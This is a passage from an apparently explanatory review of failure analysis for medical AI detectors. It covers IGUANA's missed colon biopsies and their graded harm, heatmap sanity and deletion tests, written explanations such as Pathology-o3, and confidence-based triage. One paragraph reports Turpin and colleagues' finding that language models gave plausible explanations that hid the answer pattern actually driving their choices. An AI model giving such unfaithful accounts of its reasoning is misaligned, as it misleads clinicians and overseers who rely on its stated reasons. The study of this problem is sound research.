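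The definite cancer was an adenocarcinoma made up mostly of signet-ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. This form is rare in the colon, and the reviewers suspect that IGUANA missed it because of its unusual appearance. IGUANA recognises a hyperplastic polyp largely by the saw-toothed outline of its glands, but 11 of the 31 missed polyps belonged to a variant rich in goblet cells (normal mucus-producing cells) and had few or no serrations. Evans and colleagues call this an example of hidden stratification and recommend adding the rarer variants to the training data.

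Other misses came from the way IGUANA combines its findings. In one adenoma, it correctly marked a small abnormal area but classified the whole slide as normal because the rest of it was normal. It overlooked another abnormal fragment because the fragment was too small to be included in the network of glands. It also had trouble with ulcers, bacteria on the surface of the bowel and granulomas (clusters of immune cells), none of which its gland model covers.

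These explanations are useful because each suggests a repair and identifies slides that pathologists should not leave to IGUANA. The reviewers could give them only because they knew what IGUANA measures. With a detector built on 2,560 unnamed numbers per tile, they could have described the missed polyps but only guessed why it missed them. Even with IGUANA, they could not explain why it missed several slides of acute and chronic inflammation whose features it should have detected.

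Calculating a miss rate also requires the total number of cases. IGUANA missed 11 slides of collagenous colitis, one of the two main forms of microscopic colitis. Those misses would be a much more serious weakness if it had found only two other slides of the condition than if it had found 200.

### What the misses would have done to patients

The clinical team read each patient's history, records and endoscopy findings and graded the harm the miss would have caused. They used a five-point scale the Royal College of Pathologists had published for reviewing pathologists' errors. For 129 patients, IGUANA had analysed every colon sample from the examination, so the team could judge the whole case. They also graded all 219 missed slides with available patient records as if each had been the patient's only slide.

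| Harm | Patients, judged on the whole case (129) | Slides, each judged as the only one (219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 (88.4%) | 42.9% |
| Minimal, such as a delay of under three months | 10 (7.8%) | 41.1% |
| Minor, such as a delay of over three months | 3 (2.3%) | 14.6% |
| Moderate, with moderate damage to health | 1 (0.8%) | 0.9% |
| Major, such as the loss of an organ, or death | 1 (0.8%) | 0.5% |

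For the 114 unharmed patients, the team recorded 117 reasons the miss would not have mattered. In 40 instances, biopsies from elsewhere in the colon showed the same disease. In 39, the slide came from a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed, and in 18 the abnormality was too slight for doctors to act on. Most of the other patients were already receiving the right care or had symptoms that were mild or went away.

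Of the 15 patients who would have come to harm, 11 would have had their treatment delayed. Most had inflammatory disease. The one case of major harm was presumably the signet-ring cancer.

A system can miss a finding and still flag the patient. Evans and Snead describe a study in which Paige Prostate missed five cores containing cancer. In four of the five cases, the software detected cancer in another core from the same patient, and the fifth patient was already under surveillance for a small tumour. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* reports that a system missed 38 lung opacities but still flagged 25 of those X-rays as abnormal.

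When the team judged each slide on its own, 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm. When they graded whole cases, 27 of 177 slides (15%) belonged to patients who would have been harmed. This is the fairest comparison because both figures count slides rather than patients. Evans and colleagues consider the 57.1% inflated, which it is for these patients, but it is closer to the risk for someone who has only one biopsy.

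The safeguards also seem to have worked only against the milder harms. In both gradings, two slides led to moderate harm and one to major harm. Three slides are too few to prove much, but these misses matter most, and nothing else in the patients' care made up for them.

### How far to trust the harm grading

Evans and colleagues conclude that IGUANA may be more suitable for adoption than its error rate suggests. It missed something in 7.9% of the 2,080 patients, but only 15 patients (0.7%) would definitely have come to harm. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the team could not judge the whole case for 34 of the patients with misses.

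The figure for serious harm is much less certain. With one major event among 2,080 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 80,000 to one in 370. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year could have anywhere from one such event every eight years to 27 a year.

The pathologists who re-read the slides knew the original diagnosis and knew that IGUANA had missed it. Someone who knows that a slide contains a small adenoma will find it more easily, and may also be more willing to call it subtle. The clinicians also had the benefit of hindsight. They judged two misses harmless because the patients' symptoms had gone away on their own, which nobody could have counted on at the time.

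The people who graded the errors were not all independent of the people who built the tool. Simon Graham, the first author of the original IGUANA paper, and two of his colleagues on that paper are co-authors of the review. The publication record for Graham and colleagues lists him at a company, Histofy, which is also among the affiliations in the review. An independent team should repeat the grading, because whether a delay would have harmed a patient is often a matter of judgement. The overlap is no reason to think that the grades are wrong, and people who know a tool well are best placed to explain its errors.

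The review also lacks a comparison with pathologists, whose misses are often harmless too. Evans and Snead cite a study by Kronz and colleagues that found 87 missed lesions in the prostate biopsies of 3,251 patients. Finding them would have changed the care of 15 patients and possibly 17 more. Evans and Snead also cite a review of 116 studies in which a second pathologist disagreed with the first in a median of 18.3% of cases, with major disagreements in 5.9%. These percentages are hard to compare with IGUANA's because the studies used 81 different definitions of a major disagreement. To learn whether IGUANA does more harm than a pathologist, researchers would need pathologists to read the same slides under ordinary conditions and clinicians to grade both sets of misses without knowing which were IGUANA's.

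The review therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Evans and colleagues draw. At Coventry, most of IGUANA's misses would have been harmless, largely because endoscopists took several samples and removed polyps on sight. A hospital that takes fewer samples would have less protection. IGUANA might also miss different cases there. Its developers tested it on three outside collections, but the review covered only the errors from Coventry.

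### Misses that pathologists would also make

Models and pathologists both have more trouble with small lesions. When IGUANA missed an abnormality, the reviewers' most common explanation was that it occupied a tiny part of the slide. The pattern is clearest in lymph-node metastases. *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* (Almobayed, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 42 slides from CAMELYON16 and its successor, CAMELYON17. The model found 94.6% of the metastases larger than 2 mm, 79.2% of the micrometastases and 68.4% of the isolated tumour cells (deposits smaller than 0.2 mm). It also did best on the largest deposits and worst on the smallest at each of five centres when the researchers left that centre out of the training data. The pathologists who read the CAMELYON16 slides quickly also did far worse on micrometastases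 than on larger deposits.

The same weakness appears in clinical use. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* describes a trial at one hospital in which the algorithm by itself found all 17 of the larger metastases and all but one of the micrometastases, but only 44.4% of the isolated tumour cells. The micrometastasis it missed was in tissue burnt by the surgeon's cautery, and was visible only on a neighbouring section with an antibody stain. The pathologist using the algorithm also missed it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer*, two micrometastases appeared only on deeper sections, so no pathologist or algorithm could have found them on the slide the algorithm analysed.

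Five pathologists had similar trouble reading stomach biopsies in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system* (Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked closely at 59 samples of two common types of stomach cancer, and most of the pathologists' misses were among the 17 in which cancer filled less than 30% of the tissue.

The most careful comparison is in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025). The team tested a prostate model on 510 slides from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland. All were difficult cases in which the original pathologists had ordered an antibody stain before deciding. At a threshold of 0.50, the model missed 22 of the 250 slides with cancer. The team mixed these 22 slides with 12 others so that the pathologist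 re-reading them would not know he was looking at misses. He was given only the ordinary stain.

The first specialist called one of the 22 slides benign and 16 atypical or suspicious. A second specialist then reviewed the slides with him, using antibody stains where available. They agreed that 18 of the 22 contained at most a minimal amount of the lowest grade of cancer, and that most still did not meet the criteria for a definite cancer diagnosis. The model may not have been wrong on these slides, and if it was, a pathologist could easily have made the same mistake.

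But the model called all 22 slides benign, whereas the pathologist asked for the antibody stain on 20 of them. Evans and colleagues describe the same difference between pathologists and IGUANA. An unsure pathologist can also cut deeper into the tissue, ask a colleague or check what the endoscopist saw. IGUANA can only call a slide normal or abnormal, so a slide that would have made a pathologist hesitate can be reported as normal.

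Misses that a model shares with human readers matter more when it serves as a second reader than when it replaces a reader. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes a study of head and neck slides in which pathologists assisted by a model missed a diagnosis 35 times. The model was also wrong in 19 of these instances, all from six cases with features such as artefacts, awkward cuts or a cancer hidden beneath a normal surface. Pathologists reading without the model had found the cancer in four of the six cases, so its output may have caused some of the shared errors.

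### Misses that pathologists would not make

Mohs surgeons remove a skin cancer in layers and examine each one under the microscope until they see no more tumour. If they overlook some, they may stop too soon. Villiamsson, Fornstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, built a detector for these slides on the foundation model Prov-GigaPath, using tissue from a hospital in Gothenburg. It missed one of 113 tumours on test slides from the same hospital and five of 41 on slides from Helsinki. All six were very small. The five from Helsinki often lay in scar tissue or folds, and many were hard even for experts to see.

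At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, the detector missed 22 of 114 tumours. The review there, by contrast, found clearly detectable tumour in 16 of the 22 slides and only tiny specks in the other six. Finding those 16 would have raised the detector's sensitivity at Radboud from 81% to 95%. Its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was higher at Radboud (92%) than in Helsinki (90%) because Radboud had supplied a larger share of tumour-free slides, which the detector rarely flagged.

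Villiamsson and colleagues suggest that the scanner, the way the laboratory cut the tissue or the age of the slides may be responsible, although an expert found the slides generally well preserved. The review cannot separate these possibilities. That would take a controlled experiment, such as rescanning the Radboud slides on the Gothenburg scanner.

Three of the 22 misses in the prostate study were just as surprising: high-grade cancers, from two patients, that both pathologists recognised without knowing the model's answer. The tissue was crushed and folded, which partly hid the cancer's structure, and the original pathologists had ordered an extra stain to confirm that the tumour came from the prostate. Still, Blilie and colleagues think a pathologist would have been very unlikely to miss these cancers.

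When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20, the model caught four of the six minimal cancers it had missed at the Norwegian hospital, but none of the three high-grade ones. It had given these obvious cancers lower scores than most of the minimal ones. A pathologist who assumed that the model struggles with the same slides she does would therefore have trusted it on the high-grade cancers it missed.

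At a threshold of 0.01, the model detected all 250 cancers, but false alarms rose from 23 to 75 of the 260 benign slides. That increase is acceptable if the alternative is to stain every slide. However, the researchers compared the thresholds on these same slides, and even an independent test that detected all of 250 cancers would not rule out a miss rate of about 1.2%.

A fourth miss in that study was probably ductal adenocarcinoma, a rare type of prostate cancer that the developers had not specifically trained the model to detect. This miss resembles IGUANA's failure to detect a signet-ring cancer. Pathologists also overlook rare forms, and Evans and Snead cite a study of 4,192 prostate cores in which rare appearance and small tumour size were among the reasons for human errors. But a pathologist can learn about a rare cancer from a textbook, whereas a model usually needs many examples.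 The pathologists in the stomach study found all ten signet-ring cancers, with and without software. The software's developers had foreseen the difficulty and trained a separate network to tell signet-ring cells from goblet cells, which look similar. Goblet cells are plentiful in the healthy colon, which may be why IGUANA classified the cancer as normal tissue.

Bahmad and colleagues argue that human errors often come from oversight or fatigue, while AI systems may systematically repeat errors in similar cases. The missed goblet-cell-rich polyps fit this pattern of repeated error, and the 16 tumours at Radboud may too. But human errors are more systematic than this contrast suggests, since pathologists also tend to miss small tumours and unusual forms. A clearer difference is that pathologists' misses are mostly on slides that other pathologists would find difficult, while models also miss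 some cases that pathologists would not find difficult.

### What an error review cannot find

An error review starts from disagreements between the model and the reference standard, so it cannot find errors that the two share. Suppose 100 slides contain cancer. The pathologists who supply the reference diagnoses miss five, and the model misses ten, including four of those five. The reviewers see six misses among 95 known cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 90%. The four slides that both missed count as correctly identified normal slides, so the reviewers don't examine them. Almobayed and colleagues acknowledge that some tissue labelled as normal in their slides may contain small, unmarked metastases.

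The fifth cancer, which only the model found, counts as a false positive. Evans and colleagues reviewed only false negatives, so they would not have come across it. The original IGUANA study examined the highest-scoring false positives and found that several were labelling errors. Villiamsson and colleagues reviewed both false positives and false negatives and corrected five labels, including one for a small carcinoma that the detector had found and the pathologists had missed.

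Such corrections improve the labels, but they also favour the model. When reviewers re-read only the slides on which the model disagreed with the label, every label they change turns an apparent error into a success. Correcting a label that the model agreed with would count against the model, but the reviewers never re-read those slides. Re-reading a random sample of them as well would remove most of this bias, but it would take more of the pathologists' time.

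A review can also cover only the errors a model made during testing. *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer* reports that a model detected all 19 slides with metastases and raised false alarms on four of the ten without. The researchers could see from the false alarms that it mistook normal immune tissue for tumour. They had no missed metastases to examine, so they learned nothing about what the model misses, even though its miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

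Finally, the archive has to contain the kinds of cases that cause errors. Evans and colleagues used consecutive patients, which is the best way to get a realistic mix, but a condition that affects one patient in 5,000 would still have had a 66% chance of being absent from their 2,080. Other researchers remove difficult slides on purpose. *AI for pathologists*, a study of a commercial program that looks for lymph node metastases, excluded slides with artefacts, necrosis (dead tissue), poor staining, very little lymph node tissue or an equivocal diagnosis. Such a test would probably have excluded the crushed and folded prostate cancers that Blilie and colleagues found.

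## Tests of whether explanations reveal errors

The reviewers of IGUANA could explain some of its misses because they knew which features it measured. Most detectors have no named features, so developers add an explanation afterwards, usually a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

People want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find failure modes before a hospital uses the detector. A pathologist wants to notice when the result for the slide in front of her is wrong. A patient or regulator wants to know what a decision was based on. All of this is called transparency, but an explanation that helps the developer may be useless to the pathologist or the patient.

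### How heatmaps work

Grad-CAM is a common method for making heatmaps from gradients, which measure how much a score would change if something inside the network changed slightly. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a network for chest X-rays. The network's last layer of image features divides the X-ray into a grid of 10 by 10 squares and holds 1,024 numbers for each square, one for each pattern it has learned. Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight, which is the average gradient of the score for a finding, such as a collapsed lung, with respect to that pattern. The value of the map at square $u$ is

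$$L(u) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{k} \alpha_k A_k(u)\right)$$

where $A_k(u)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in that square and $\alpha_k$ is the pattern's weight. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In this network, the squares add up to the score, apart from a constant, if the negative values are kept. The map therefore shows how the evidence for the score is spread over the image, but does not independently check whether the score is right.

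Explanations are easier to get from slide detectors, because they already compute a weight $a_k$ for each tile. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a foundation model for brain tissue examined during surgery, plots these attention weights on the slide to check whether meaningful regions support the predictions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (2024) also describes methods that use the weights directly as importance scores.

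A tile's attention weight shows only how much the tile counts in the average. Its effect on the score also depends on what the tile contains. Suppose one tile has a weight of 0.5 and evidence for cancer worth 0.2, while another has a weight of 0.1 and evidence worth 5. If the detector multiplies each tile's weight by its evidence and adds the results, the first tile contributes 0.1 to the score and the second contributes 0.5, yet the first is brighter on the attention map. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that tiles with low attention can contribute substantially to a prediction. *GCE-MIL* (2026) states that training adjusts the weights to make the classification accurate and does nothing to make them good evidence.

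Neither kind of map shows which features of a region mattered, as *CPathOGen* (2026) notes. A gland might appear bright on the map because of the shape of its nuclei or because of the stain.

### Does the map depend on the model?

If a heatmap explains a model, it should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests of this. One replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones. The other trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels, from which it can learn nothing useful about the task.

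*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose heatmaps did not depend on the model's parameters in tests by Adebayo and colleagues. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no information about the model, produces images that look much like heatmaps. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar maps whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. A person looking at such a map would see the outline of the digit and might conclude that the network had recognised it.

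*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. So a method that fails on simple images may still be useful on others.

Passing also proves little, because a map can depend on the model without showing what the model used. Deletion tests check this more directly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes covering parts of an image in order, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important parts first. However, a partly covered scan doesn't look like a real one, so the model may react to the covering itself. Even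 a perfectly faithful map would show only which tissue the model used, not whether the model assessed it correctly.

### The right place and the wrong diagnosis

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and others marked the same findings independently. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, but the map's brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

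The fault may lie with the maps rather than the network. The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* reports that the team suspected the problem came from stretching a map of 14 by 14 squares over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each square is then about 140 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a small lesion.

In their comparison with radiologists, Saporta and colleagues used only X-rays on which the network had correctly found the condition. Their study therefore shows that maps often point to the wrong place when the network is right. It does not show whether a map that points to the right place means the diagnosis is right, which is what a pathologist wants to know.

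Hernandez and colleagues tested this with their breast detectors. For each slide, they calculated how often a tile from the expert-outlined lesion received more attention than a tile from elsewhere. This happened 79–84% of the time, and the rate was about the same whether the detector classified the slide correctly or not. The detector classified only 22% of the slides with atypical ductal hyperplasia correctly and called 35% of them benign. Seeing the lesion highlighted would not have helped a pathologist decide which of these results to believe. Two other designs for combining the tiles gave the same result with at least three of the four foundation models.

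The maps would also have been hard to use for finding lesions. On 60–73% of the atypical slides, none of the 16 tiles with the most attention lay in the outlined lesion. The lesions were so small that this could happen even though their tiles ranked high overall. On a slide of 11,000 tiles, a lesion tile that outranks 82% of the others still has about 2,000 tiles above it. Averaging each tile's attention with that of its neighbours improved the overall ranking but made the top 16 miss the lesion even more often. Some of the top 16 tiles may have contained atypia that the experts had not outlined, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower.

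Atypia is a severe test because a pathologist who has found the lesion may still find it hard to diagnose. In a lymph node, she can often confirm a metastasis by looking at the tumour cells that a heatmap highlights. The map could help her even when the detector is wrong, by leading her to a lesion that it had called benign. But she would be using the map to decide where to look, and would still have to make the diagnosis herself. Developers often use heatmaps as evidence about the detector instead. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents heatmaps that pathologists confirmed as consistent with tumour regions, and calls them qualitative evidence. Given what Hernandez and colleagues found, that confirmation is weak evidence that the detector's diagnoses are correct.

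### Using heatmaps to catch wrong results

A map that highlights something absurd, such as the corner of an X-ray, might still be a sign of an error. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on more than 300,000 decisions by each of two networks. They trained the networks at one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch.

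For each map, the researchers divided the share of the colouring that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 96% of the colouring, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1.6 was typical of one of the networks, DenseNet-121, whether its flags were right or wrong.

The table shows how well two signals separated that network's correct flags from its false alarms, measured by AUC. The signals are the map's concentration on the chest and the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold.

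| Where the X-rays came from | Concentration of the map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At two of the three sites, the map was no better than guessing at identifying errors. It carried some information in Hanoi, but in the opposite direction from the training hospital, where predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often after accounting for confidence. A warning system set up at the training hospital would therefore have used the map the wrong way round in Hanoi, where adding it to a system based on confidence lowered the AUC by 0.023. Across both networks and all sites, the results rule out an AUC improvement of more than 0.011.

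In Hanoi, 57% of this network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

Maps helped a little with missed findings, but only after the researchers refitted the warning system with labelled cases from the new hospital. The AUC then rose by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four comparisons at the outside sites. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those labelled cases to adjust its thresholds.

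These maps had passed the randomisation test, so they reflected what the networks had learned. They probably failed as warnings because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest too. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish the correct lung from the other one, and the team did not test whether radiologists would notice more. But a radiologist faces a similar difficulty, because a false alarm has no real lesion to compare with the map. She still has to decide whether the highlighted tissue is diseased, as she would without the map.

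### Justifying a case and auditing a model

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of this kind cannot support decisions about individual patients. When a map highlights a region, doctors tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have looked for there. The paper recommends rigorous testing inside and outside the developer's hospitals, and cautions against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that such explanations leave.

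The best reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), largely concedes the point about images. If a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. But each entry in a health record has a meaning, so if an explanation attributes a prediction to a patient's glucose level, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense.

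They also object to treating validation as the alternative to explanation, since developers can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation that exposes an implausible model could save the cost of a trial. This is a good argument, particularly for opaque detectors, because a test can reveal a failure only if the test slides include a case that causes it. Ghassemi and colleagues may not disagree, since according to Cinà and colleagues they accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general.

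Heatmaps have helped researchers find shortcuts. The maps that Zech and colleagues made of their pneumonia classifier highlighted the metal token that identified the hospital. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps together with artificially altered X-rays to expose the shortcuts in COVID-19 models. In pathology, *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024) planted shortcuts by altering tiles in ways that matched the slide's label. Attention maps generally highlighted the relevant regions, but how reliably they did so depended on the kind and number of shortcuts.

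Unreliable maps can still be useful in an audit because the developer looks at many of them and can test whatever she suspects. If the maps highlight the token on several X-rays, she can cover it and see whether the scores change. A doctor looking at one map for one patient usually can't run such a test.

Audits work best for common, visible shortcuts. A developer who looks at 20 maps is almost certain to see a token light up at least once if it is bright on 30% of all the maps, but has only an 18% chance if it is bright on 1%. Some shortcuts also have no location. The colours of a particular scanner, for example, affect every tile, so no number of maps can single them out.

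Finding some errors requires a controlled experiment, such as rescanning the slides. The method in *CPathOGen* instead generates altered tissue images, checks that each has the requested change, and records how the model's prediction responds. Unlike a heatmap, this can show which tissue feature affects the prediction, but only for features that someone chooses to alter.

### Models that people can read

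Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, proposes avoiding the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) argues that an added explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model's calculations in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

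The pneumonia researchers could correct the asthma pattern in logistic regression because the weight they saw was the weight the model used, which is the reason Rudin gives. Cinà and colleagues also recommend a readable model wherever one is adequate, and cite one for predicting stroke that matched the most accurate methods.

A tissue image, however, consists of pixels, which people or a network must first turn into meaningful measurements. If people choose the measurements, the model can miss whatever they left out, as IGUANA did with granulomas. If a network learns them, the model becomes partly opaque again. For example, a pathologist can check how a model adds up scores for "enlarged nuclei" and "invasion", but an opaque network may have produced the score for enlarged nuclei, and it could have based that score on the stain rather than the size of the nuclei.

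Even so, a named score gives her something to check. If the score indicates enlarged nuclei but she sees small ones, she has found an error that a heatmap might not have revealed. Researchers are also extending the approach to images. *The Allure of Simplicity* cites a model by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues (2021) that classifies masses on mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases. Whether a hospital should choose a readable model depends on how many cancers it would miss compared with the best opaque one. Rudin's argument is a good reason for developers to make that comparison before assuming that a readable model is less accurate.

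### Written reasons

Some newer systems produce written explanations of their results, which can give more detail than a heatmap, which shows only a location. An explanation might state that a region contains crowded glands with dark nuclei. A pathologist can check whether it does, but that check does not show whether the dark nuclei affected the result.

Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists* describes one such project, Pathology-CoT, which Wang, Huang and colleagues published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in July 2026. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a series of written reasoning steps.) The team recorded how eight pathologists moved around slides and zoomed in, removed incidental movements, and used eye-tracking to check that the pathologists had looked at the remaining views. A model that handles both images and text then drafted a reason for examining each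 view, and pathologists accepted, edited or rejected each draft.

The team used these records to build Pathology-o3. It scans a slide at low magnification, picks regions in the way the pathologists did, and passes close-up views of them to a vision-language model. On lymph nodes from patients with colorectal cancer, it flagged every slide with metastases, and 15.5% of the slides it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 found 87.5% of the positive slides, and 53.3% of its flags were false alarms. On a second collection, Pathology-o3 found 97.6%, but 37.1% of its flags were false alarms. (Part of that increase could simply reflect a smaller share of positive slides.)

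These figures measure whether the results were right, and they are encouraging for a general-purpose system. But neither the figures nor the pathologists' approval of the drafts shows whether the written reasons produced the results. The model wrote each draft after a pathologist had chosen the view, so even an approved draft may not give the pathologist's own reason for looking there, let alone the reason for a later result from Pathology-o3.

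For *CPathAgent* (2025), researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sets of image crops with fragments of the slide's pathology report and had it write step-by-step reasoning. A model trained on this text learns to write what a pathologist might plausibly say. *PathCoT* (2025) tests its written reasoning on a large set of pathology questions, but a correct answer could still come with a reason that played no part in producing it.

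Experiments on language models show that an explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave plausible arguments for the answer but almost never mentioned the pattern. The models were older and the questions were not medical, but a pathology system could similarly base its answer on a stain and cite the nuclei in its explanation.

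Researchers could test a written explanation the same way they test a heatmap. If a system attributes its result to enlarged nuclei, they can shrink the nuclei in the image and leave everything else unchanged. If the result stays the same across many such slides, the system probably did not base it on the enlarged nuclei.

Pathology-o3's list of selected regions is more trustworthy than its written explanation, because the vision-language model receives close-up views of only those regions. If a small metastasis lies outside them, a pathologist can see that the model had no close-up view of it. The list doesn't show how the model interpreted the regions it did receive.

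### What patients and regulators need

Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* argues that opaque clinical AI violates a patient's right to autonomy. A patient needs information to make her own decisions, but a heatmap or a written description of cell nuclei would rarely provide it. If a detector classifies her lymph nodes as normal, she would want to know how often it misses cancer in patients like her and whether a pathologist also examined the slide. A full account of how the detector processed her slide might not include this information, and she could learn it without anyone understanding how the model works.

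A regulator deciding whether to allow a detector needs to know its error rates, the kinds of patients and scanners it was tested on, and the uses its maker intends. Explanations can help the regulator ask better questions, for instance by revealing that a detector relies on marks from one laboratory, but heatmaps cannot replace the error rates.

Reasons matter more when a patient wants to contest a decision, such as a refusal of treatment. She needs the reasons that actually determined the decision, and a plausible explanation written afterwards could mislead her. Babic and colleagues, as quoted by HealthExec, would use a readable model from the start for decisions where fair procedure matters in this way, and accept some loss of accuracy. That is harder to defend for a cancer detector, because lower accuracy could mean more missed cancers.

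## Tests of whether a model can signal its own errors

Chapagai and colleagues found that a network's confidence was a better guide than its heatmaps to its false alarms on chest X-rays. This suggests another way to handle failures that nobody can list in advance. A laboratory could run the detector and try to recognise which of its outputs are probably wrong, which is called failure detection. Each slide gets a confidence score, and the laboratory accepts the detector's output if the score is above a cut-off and sends the slide to a pathologist if it is below.

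If a confidence score reliably flagged the slides a detector was likely to get wrong, a hospital could send those to a pathologist and leave some others unread, even without understanding how the detector works. But the score comes from the same opaque model, or from another one, so it needs testing too.

### Calibration

Most networks return a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of these. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the slides to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping cases with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

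$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of that group the model gets right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the model's average confidence in that group. An error of 0.16 means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 16 percentage points on average.

A detector can be well calibrated and still produce confidence scores that do not help to find its errors. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of slides and gives every slide a confidence of 0.99. It is perfectly calibrated, but because the scores are all the same, they cannot be used to distinguish the slides it got wrong from those it got right. A detector that is always far too confident can be more useful for finding errors if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its correct ones.

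### Keeping some slides and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases in which its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and the selective error rate is the share of those it gets wrong. *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option" of Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s.

Suppose a detector reads 10,000 slides and gets 100 wrong. The laboratory sends the 2,000 slides with the lowest confidence scores to a pathologist, who corrects any errors among them. The benefit depends on how many of the 100 errors are in those 2,000 slides.

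| | Errors in the 2,000 slides sent | Errors in the 8,000 slides kept | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 80 | 20 | 0.25% |
| New hospital | 30 | 70 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 slides chosen at random | 20 | 80 | 1.0% |

The confidence score removes four-fifths of the errors at the original hospital, but at the new one it is barely better than choosing slides at random and leaves three and a half times as many errors. The output does not show this change, because the detector still sends 2,000 slides and keeps 8,000. The detector is also right on 99% of slides in both places, so testing its overall accuracy at the new hospital would not reveal the change either, and someone would have to check how many of the errors are among the slides it keeps.

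### The confident miss

A miss is hardest to catch when the detector is confident that the slide is normal. If a detector gives a slide a probability of cancer $p$, its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is least confident about slides that score near 0.5. A laboratory might send every slide that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to a pathologist. She would then see a tumour slide that scored 0.3 but not one that scored 0.02, because the detector would have classed it as normal with 98% confidence.

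The laboratory could extend the range down to 0.01 to catch that tumour, but this is the same as lowering the operating threshold and adds just as many slides to read. So for missed cancers, this kind of confidence score adds nothing to the score the laboratory already had. The three high-grade prostate cancers in the study by Blilie and colleagues were missed in this way, so a pathologist checking the doubtful cases first would have reached them after most of the minimal cancers.

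A laboratory needs information beyond the detector's score to catch a cancer that the detector has confidently missed. That information might come from a different calculation on the same network, a separate model that recognises unfamiliar tissue, or a person.

### Conformal prediction

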